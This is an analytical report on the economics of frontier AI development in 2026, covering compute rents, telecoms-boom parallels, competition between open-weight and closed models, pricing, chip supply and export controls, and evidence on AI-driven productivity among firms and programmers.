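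A downturn can give the strongest developers more compute. Other companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so their cuts could free a lot of chips. If a developer cuts its budget by 20% but rents fall by 30%, it can rent about 14% more compute. The lower rents apply only to new contracts, and the developer needs cash to sign them. Bankruptcy would not necessarily take chips out of use, since creditors would usually want to sell them or rent them out.

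Whether the market falls lead to a slowdown depends mainly on whether they spread from stocks to credit. Shareholders can lose trillions while lenders keep financing construction. If lenders stop, even companies with paying customers may struggle to replace old loans. Announced spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest hyperscalers pay on their bonds are therefore better signs of a coming slowdown than the Nasdaq.

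### The telecoms boom of the 1990s

The closest precedent for a debt-financed boom in useful infrastructure is the expansion of telecommunications in the late 1990s. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Many executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing roughly 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic was really doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. Engineers also learned to send many more signals through each fibre, so existing cables could carry much of the new traffic.

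Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment, much as Nvidia has supported some of its customers. When the customers' revenue fell short, they could not repay the loans, and Lucent lost both the money and future sales. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network companies, went bankrupt in 2002. Croucher cites Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond research on the investment surge and the bankruptcies that followed. Demand eventually caught up, and people used the networks that the failed companies had built.

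Better methods could have a similar effect in AI. If a new model needs a tenth of the compute to do the same work, the same data centres can serve ten times as many requests. If demand grew only threefold, the data centres' owners would lose money, although users would have cheaper and better AI. Rapid technical progress can therefore coincide with a financial bust and even contribute to it.

The comparison is misleading in other respects. After the crash, most of the new fibre lay unused, whereas in 2026 AI companies could not get enough chips and rents were rising. The hyperscalers are also far more profitable than most of the new telecoms companies were. These differences make an immediate glut less likely, but they do not protect companies that order too much for 2028 or 2029.

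AI is also more vulnerable because most of its chips may be obsolete within about six years, whereas fibre can last for decades and could still be used once demand caught up. If demand for AI took seven years to arrive, a data centre's building and electrical equipment would still be useful, but the owner would have to replace the chips, which are most of the cost.

The telecoms precedent is therefore more reassuring about the use of AI than about progress at the frontier. People could build new internet services on existing networks, and businesses could similarly keep using existing models after an AI bust. But a long credit squeeze would leave frontier developers with fewer new chips for experiments.

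## Competition among developers and the move to other suppliers

A developer's spending on new models depends on its rivals as well as its investors. Competition gives each company a reason to train a stronger model before the others do. But it also lets customers switch to suppliers that did little of the original work, and it lowers prices, which leaves less money for research.

### The race to train

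MacCarthy and Klaus describe the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to train a new frontier model or hold back. The table gives invented profits, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B trains |
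|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A trains | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A earns 4 by training and 3 by holding back. If B trains, A earns 2 by training and 1 by holding back. Training is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore train and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back.

One way to get these numbers is to assume that each developer earns 3 without a new model, that training costs 1, and that a developer that trains alone takes 2 from its rival. If both train, neither takes anything. Call the cost c and the captured profit s. Training alone then earns 3 + s − c instead of 3, and training against a rival that also trains earns 3 − c instead of 3 − s. In both cases, training pays when

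s > c

A shortage of chips raises the cost c, because a developer that trains has to turn away paying customers. If c rises to 2.5, a developer that trains alone earns 2.5, less than the 3 it earns by holding back, so neither developer gains by starting. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarce data-centre capacity to weaken the race in this way. They add that a shortage makes a rival less likely to produce a model that takes customers, which lowers s.

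Fast imitation also lowers s. Suppose training costs 1, a one-year lead is worth 2, and a shorter lead is worth proportionally less. If a rival catches up in six months, the lead is worth 1 and the developer only breaks even. If the rival catches up in three months, the lead is worth 0.5 and the developer loses money. In practice, an early lead may be worth more than this because some customers stay after the rival has caught up.

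The example also assumes that new models only move existing customers between developers. If a new model brings its developer additional business worth more than c, both developers earn more by training than by holding back, and there is no dilemma. Demand for coding and other work by AI agents grew very fast in early 2026, so new business has probably been a large part of what developers gain from training.

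So far, the chip shortage has not visibly weakened competition among developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept buying more compute as rental prices rose. One reason may be that a single frontier training run is a small part of a developer's compute spending. Experiments cost much more, but they also help a company make its existing products cheaper.

xAI shows that a shortage can make holding back profitable, since it earns money by renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic. But Anthropic got the chips, so the total available for frontier work did not fall. xAI also planned to expand its second Memphis site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips, so it had not left the race either. Developers could instead agree to hold back together, if each could check that the others were doing so.

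### How followers catch up

A developer that is behind can start with methods that others have published. DeepSeek described how to train a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and other developers could then use the method without having to rediscover it.

Distillation is a more direct form of copying. The follower gives a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a school mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, that model solved only 47%, and the training took much more compute.

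Developers that keep their models' weights private try to stop competitors from training on the models' answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Blocking such accounts slows distillation but cannot fully prevent it, because competitors can still get answers from a model that is sold to the public.

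Followers also pay less because training gets cheaper while they wait. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year and chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost falls ninefold a year. A run that cost the leader $140 million would cost about $67 million four months later and $16 million after a year. The follower saves this much only if it knows the newer methods. It also avoids many of the leader's failed experiments, which may save it even more.

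### The gap between open-weight and closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a single scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

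The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Measuring the gap just after a release therefore makes followers look closer than they usually are.

Open-weight developers have closed much of their gap with proprietary ones since 2023. On SemiAnalysis's combined score from four benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Progress since then is less clear. Raschka measured the gap at release as 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Dborin had predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the gap would close on that date, but Raschka's figure for it was 93 days.

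Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI uses its own capability index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* considers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
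|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined score, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer gap on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, or that more of the test questions have entered their training data. A company's own work resembles a private benchmark because developers have not trained models on it. The three-month estimate therefore probably understates the gap that business customers experience. It may also understate the technical gap, since frontier developers have stronger models they have not released.

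Mozilla's estimate also shows how much forecasts of convergence depend on the assumed growth rates. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the length of tasks models could handle doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's newer estimate for the frontier is a doubling every 3.5 months, and at that rate closed models would slowly pull further ahead.

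The open-weight gap differs from the gap between China and the United States. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba said the model's performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Raschka's comparison omits the model because customers cannot download it.

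### Prices and the money left for research

The leading closed developers cut their prices within days of each other in November. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported on 9 November that Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Eight days later OpenAI matched those prices with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day at 25% less per token than its previous model.

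| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

Price per token is an imperfect guide to the cost of a job, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon cost an average of $6.86 per task in the firm's test of coding agents, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Their scores were within a point of each other. OpenAI reported a larger cost difference between two of its own models, with Sol coming within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

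A price cut reduces the money available for research by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. Suppose a developer sells some work for $10 and spends $5 on running the model. If it lowers the price to $8, its gross profit falls from $5 to $3, and it must sell two-thirds more to fund the same research. If better methods also cut the running cost to $3, the profit stays at $5. A developer that matches its rivals' price cuts without lowering its running costs must therefore spend less on research or find more customers.

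Open-weight models put more pressure on prices because anyone with the hardware can sell access to them. Companies that host the same model compete with each other and do not need to recover the cost of training it, so prices fall towards the cost of running the chips. In September, Mozilla found that an open-weight model priced at 30% of Claude Fable 5 scored two points below it on an Artificial Analysis index. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

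Prices can also rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first increase in the list price of an open-weight model. Customers can avoid such an increase if another company hosts the same weights for less, but every host needs chips and pays more for them when they are scarce.

### Customers who switch

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes professionals as quick to switch to cheaper models if performance holds up. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, gained ground on Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026 because of its lower prices, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter.

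Some large companies are moving work to open-weight models. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, says that the telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small price differences matter. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million a year on AI, but by July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million. It has begun sending some user requests to open-weight models.

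Companies can use more than one supplier. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, describes software that chooses a model for each request, sending simple questions to small models and complex ones to expensive models. The customer sets the priorities, such as cost, speed or which companies may see its data.

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, which cost $1 each on a frontier model and 10 cents each on a cheap one. Using the frontier model for everything costs $1,000. If a router sends 800 easy tasks to the cheap model, the total falls to $280. If the cheap model fails at 80 and the frontier model has to repeat them, the total is $360. But if finding each failure also takes $5 of an employee's time, the total rises to $760 and most of the saving is gone. Routing therefore works best where a program can detect bad answers.

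#### Shares of usage and spending

OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to models from many developers, publishes the most detailed figures on switching. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

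Token counts overstate how much valuable work has moved to other suppliers. AI agents used 79% of the platform's tokens in November, and they reread their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. In October, 99% of their tokens were input. Much of that input is already stored text, which costs customers about an eighth as much as new input and far less than output.

Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, while the average price per token fell 84%. Closed models lost most of their share of usage that year, but their revenue on the platform must have grown about sixfold even if they had received all the spending in January. Since early October, however, spending has grown more slowly than token use, which may mean customers have started to manage their costs more carefully.

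Chinese developers have gained most of the new traffic. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese. These six processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, including 65 trillion by a single DeepSeek model, while the three US models processed 19 trillion. But Yicai Global says Chinese developers have trouble turning this traffic into revenue, because customers still choose foreign models for many high-value tasks.

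OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the whole market. Its data exclude developers' direct sales, purchases through the large cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. People who choose a platform for comparing models are also unusually willing to switch. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were far from the norm in large businesses, many of which were still experimenting with them.

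In Mozilla's survey of developers, more used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday use. Respondents most often mentioned practical obstacles, namely the cost of infrastructure (27%) and concerns about security or legal compliance (26%), while only 17% said that the models were not good enough. Better tools and hosting could remove much of the gap in everyday use without any improvement in the models.

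### Other chip suppliers

AI developers can also switch to chips from companies other than Nvidia. Google designs TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI compute. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Gemini.

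Anthropic, a frontier developer, relies heavily on alternatives to Nvidia's chips. At the end of 2025, its site in Indiana had Trainium chips with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, perhaps half of the company's compute. It also rents TPUs and Nvidia chips, and it signed large contracts with Amazon and Google in April 2026. Moving work between chips takes time because engineers have to adapt their software, much of which was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

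Competition between chip designers could lower prices. If Nvidia sold a chip for $40,000 and Google offered equal computing power for $20,000, a developer could buy twice as much compute from Google for the same money. But TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, and they use the same kinds of scarce memory. As long as factories are full, a cheaper chip cannot double the world's supply. Buyers will use some of the savings to bid for capacity, and profits will move from Nvidia to other designers, TSMC and the memory makers. The benefit would be larger after the shortage, when developers could spend their savings on additional chips.

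#### China and export controls

Chinese chips come from separate factories. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and other controls prevent Chinese factories from buying ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, therefore depends on older and less productive manufacturing methods. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's.

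Nvidia first responded to US export controls by making slower chips for China. The US government extended the controls to one of these, the H800, in October 2023, but DeepSeek still used 2,048 H800s to train the base model for R1 in 2024. Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying from Nvidia. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Two months later, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

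The rules could change again. MacCarthy and Klaus thought that Huang's resignation might affect US policy, although Nvidia has since reinstated him. Huang's statement to senators about smuggling may also strengthen the case for stricter enforcement. While chips are scarce, selling more of them to China would leave fewer for other customers. This would help Chinese developers and somewhat hurt US ones, but it would add little to the world's total compute until factories expanded.

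Kimi's three-month gap shows that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind on benchmarks. Some of these developers rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and they can save compute by copying others' methods. The controls may have a larger effect on how many customers Chinese developers can serve, and on their ability to lead, because finding new methods takes many more experiments than copying them.

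### Whether competition slows the frontier

Economists have found that competition can either encourage or discourage research. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied patents by British firms between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They argue that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape low profits, while firms far behind have less reason to catch up if competition will quickly remove the reward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough to one another for the first effect to matter, and their November releases, which had both higher scores and lower prices, fit it.

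The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to win repetitive work while closed developers keep the hardest tasks. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could strengthen their lead by training directly on user feedback. This would be harder to copy than published research, because a developer that releases its model's weights does not see how people use the model on other companies' machines.

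For now, competition seems to shift usage between developers much more than revenue, and to make existing abilities cheaper sooner. Whether it slows frontier progress depends on how fast the leading developers' revenue grows. In the earlier example, a price cut with unchanged running costs reduced gross profit from 50% of revenue to 37.5%. If the developer's revenue tripled, its gross profit would still rise 2.25-fold. If revenue grew by only 20%, gross profit would fall by 10%, and the company would need investors to pay for any growth in research. Anthropic's slower third quarter is therefore more relevant to frontier progress than its loss of token share on OpenRouter.

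Another warning sign is that Fable 5, one of the most expensive models, levelled off at about 11% of revenue from Anthropic's tools, as MacCarthy and Klaus report. A frontier model can still pay for itself if its methods improve the cheaper models that most customers use, but trailing developers can copy those improvements too.

If falling profits made the leading developers train less, open-weight developers could not easily replace them. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Open-weight developers could close a gap of a few months with existing methods and model outputs. After that they would have to fund their own research, and most of their traffic currently earns them very little.

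## From training larger models to putting existing ones to use

A developer might train less because its profits are falling or because its customers don't need stronger models. MacCarthy and Klaus think that most businesses don't need them, and that a shortage of data centres would help developers by turning them from training towards useful applications.

### The case for applications

The argument for this shift combines four claims. First, existing models are capable enough for almost all ordinary business uses. Second, new training costs enormous sums and brings ever smaller relative improvements. Third, revenue comes from inference, so training pays only if it wins customers. Fourth, as the supply of data centres tightens, training becomes more expensive and less likely to take customers from a rival, which weakens the prisoner's dilemma that keeps developers racing. If all four are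 true, a developer short of compute should train less and serve more customers.

MacCarthy and Klaus also draw on the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash may protect AI companies from building too much. If companies plan 1,000 data centres and the industry can support only 100, opponents who block some of the other 900 save investors money.

The theory behind this comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but slowly. It separates inventing methods from building products and from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories around electric power. Bailey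 (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in a speech in May that gains from such technologies may take time and depend on complementary innovation.

This theory is about how fast AI changes the economy, and it doesn't imply that developers should stop training models. A company that spends ten years reorganising its work around a model still benefits if the model improves every year.

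In *AI in 2026*, the investor David Cahn (2025) made a related forecast for different reasons, predicting a "Year of Delays" for data centres and artificial general intelligence but faster adoption. TSMC had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its investment by only 10%, and nobody could force it to expand. Generators, cooling units and skilled workers could also run short as many sites reached the final stages of construction at once. Adoption would continue because start-ups were selling products that large companies had struggled to build themselves.

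Cahn was right about chips and demand but wrong about capabilities, which improved faster in 2026. He also expected application companies to benefit from cheaper compute as new data centres opened. That is a problem for MacCarthy and Klaus, because applications run on the same chips as training. A shortage that discourages training also raises the cost of serving customers.

### Are existing models good enough?

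The main evidence for this shift comes from sales of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that after two months Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11% of US customers' spending on Anthropic's tools. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a share of Anthropic's revenue, but it covers only spending by 70,000 companies in data from the payments firm Ramp. These companies spent far more on Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model, according to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) interprets the plateau as a sign that clients no longer switch automatically to the newest model.

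Customers were clearly sensitive to price, but the model they preferred was still recent. Opus 4.8 came after Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so it was at most about six months old in August. Customers who chose it over Fable 5 would not necessarily have been content with models from 2024 or 2025.

An 11% share is also worth a lot of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures from the same article collected in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). If Ramp's companies are typical, Fable 5 was bringing in about $7 billion a year. Nesov's guess that its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations implies a cost of roughly $420 million at the rental price used earlier. Revenue from Fable 5 would cover that in three weeks, or six if half of it went on running the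 model. The experiments behind the model cost far more, but they also benefit cheaper models.

OpenAI's sales suggest stronger demand for new models. Its annualised revenue rose 35% within the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after a slow start to the year. The article attributes the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, although one quarter's figures can't show how much came from the new model rather than OpenAI's other products.

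Older models also fail at some tasks that newer ones can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. Few businesses need to reproduce papers. But a company's current purchases show only which uses are worthwhile with current models, so they are weak evidence of what it would buy from a better one.

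Sales figures also leave out developers' own use of strong models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a thousand researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth annually. A model that speeds up research can be worth training even if few outsiders buy it.

### Does new training still pay?

MacCarthy and Klaus's claim that returns diminish is true of the gain from each extra unit of compute, but not of the gain each year, which has grown on most measures. Skipping a final training run would free little compute for customers, so a developer that wanted to free more would have to cut experiments.

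Revenue comes from inference almost by definition, since customers pay to use a model, not to train it. The important question is how long a developer could keep selling the same model. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, a developer that stopped improving its model would have to sell about 5 to 13 times as much every year to earn the same revenue. Open-weight developers would also catch up within months.

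A developer could also protect itself by building products that customers find hard to leave. That would be a real shift to applications, and it would put the developer in competition with the start-ups Cahn describes, many of which are its customers.

### What AI has added to productivity

A strategy built on inference depends on customers gaining enough from AI to keep paying. MacCarthy and Klaus themselves doubt that this is guaranteed. They note that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from advanced AI tools because of risk, expense and doubts about productivity, and they do not expect the recent growth in AI use to continue indefinitely.

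The Bank of England's November report supports their caution. It draws on a regular survey, described in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), in which UK firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. The Bank converts this to 0.1–0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. It attributes most of the recent pickup in UK productivity to firms hiring fewer people for reasons other than AI. New AI activity accounted for almost a fifth of UK economic growth in 2026, but this appeared to come from developing and installing AI, with little yet from using it.

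*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, had similar results. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Workers report larger benefits than firms do. Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* cites a survey in which the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. If every user saved that much, the total would be about 4% of all working time, eight times the productivity gain that UK firms report.

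Differences between the surveys and the people they covered can't explain all of that gap. Saved time raises output only if people use it equally well, and workers may misjudge how much they save, as the programmers in METR's experiment did. They may also forget to subtract the time they spend checking AI's work. Heaton cites another survey in which UK workers spent 6.4 hours a week fixing what AI had produced.

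National statistics don't settle the question either. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) compares UK industries and finds that finance, which has adopted AI heavily, subtracted from productivity growth. Statisticians may be measuring finance's output badly, or other problems may have hidden AI's benefit.

World output is about $115 trillion a year, so a 0.5% gain everywhere would be worth about $575 billion, more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic last summer. That would still not be enough for the investment planned by data-centre owners, which Gartner forecasts at $3.6 trillion over five years, an average of $720 billion a year. The investment therefore depends on larger gains, which firms expect but have not yet had. UK firms expect AI to add 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years, which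 would be worth about $3 trillion a year by the end of that period if it happened worldwide.

These expectations could fail for two reasons. Models may already be good enough, but firms may be slow to reorganise around them. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* takes roughly this view, and estimates that closing the gap between ambition and results could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth. Alternatively, models may still make too many mistakes for firms to use them without constant checking, in which case better models would help more than better management. Economy-wide figures look the same in both cases. Software development offers better evidence because researchers can follow the work from one step to the next.

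### Two studies of programmers

#### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

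Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, the team compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then removed the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new user went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the team would credit AI with a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.5.

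By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use, to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once in early 2026, so the comparison cannot show its cause. Better models, automatic reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have contributed. AI could therefore have multiplied the company's output by anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09.

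The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, because it set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools and much of its code was recent. In code projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

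This company's spending also shows why AI developers like inference. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its average monthly bill for Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per programmer to $856, while pull requests per programmer rose only 1.7-fold. The company paid much more for each additional pull request, but the extra work was probably still worth the money. If a programmer costs $15,000 a month, the tool adds only about 6% to that.

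#### From writing code to releasing software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and measured output at successive stages of production. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

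| Stage | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps grew, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them.

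#### Why the results differ

The two results seem contradictory mainly because the teams stopped measuring at different stages of software development. Both teams measured pull requests, which rose 2.5-fold among GitHub's developers and between 1.5- and 2.09-fold among the company's. He and colleagues did not measure releases or the value of the added code.

Between a pull request and a release, someone has to check the change, combine it with other changes, test the result and decide whether to ship it. A study by He and colleagues found that checking came under strain. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The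 share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, meaning that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. Suppose a stage depends equally on the two:

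output = (0.5 × AI work^−3 + 0.5 × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI work raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. If people could also check 50% more work, doubling the AI work would raise output by 68%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a company can produce much more code and release only a little more software. Demirer told MIT Sloan that managers should look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

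Counting releases probably understates the benefit somewhat. GitHub's developers put almost twice as many pull requests into each release as before, so each release may contain more improvements. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

#### Better models or better use?

He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three new Claude models came out, which seems to support MacCarthy and Klaus. But by the last release, only 36 developers in the comparison were working without AI, so the estimate is imprecise. It would also miss any benefit that reached everybody.

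Demirer and colleagues used a much larger sample and found that gains coincided with major model launches and grew with each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. These tools needed better product design as well as better models, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

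The bottleneck in review can support either side. Businesses could relieve it by reorganising, as the normal-technology view recommends, or by using a model whose work needs less checking, which would take more training. The company in He and colleagues' study did both, changing its review process and giving much of the reviewing to AI.

### Are developers shifting their compute?

If developers were turning away from training, it should show in how they use their chips. They publish little about this, and the best outside figures are for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $2 billion on inference. According to leaked figures that the writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025, its inference spending with Microsoft was higher, at about $3.8 billion in 2024 and $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

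The two sources disagree about 2024, so combining them would be unwise. In the leaked figures, inference spending about tripled in a year, while OpenAI's total spending on compute a little more than doubled, so inference probably took up a larger share of the total.

But spending on training can grow even as inference takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to rise from $16 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026. If research and training took 60% of the 2025 total and only 30% of the 2026 total, spending on them would still grow from $9.6 billion to $15 billion. With total spending growing about threefold, their budget would shrink only if their share fell by more than two-thirds, and no public evidence suggests a fall that large.

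### New uses for frontier models

Other uses of AI are growing alongside chatbots and coding tools, and most of them start from a frontier model. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a personal agent that could browse websites, fill in forms and shop for a user. An agent like this takes many steps for each request, so it uses far more inference than a chatbot that answers one question. It also has to be reliable. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, that rises to about 95%. Small improvements in a model can therefore determine whether a personal agent is useful, which gives developers another reason to keep training.

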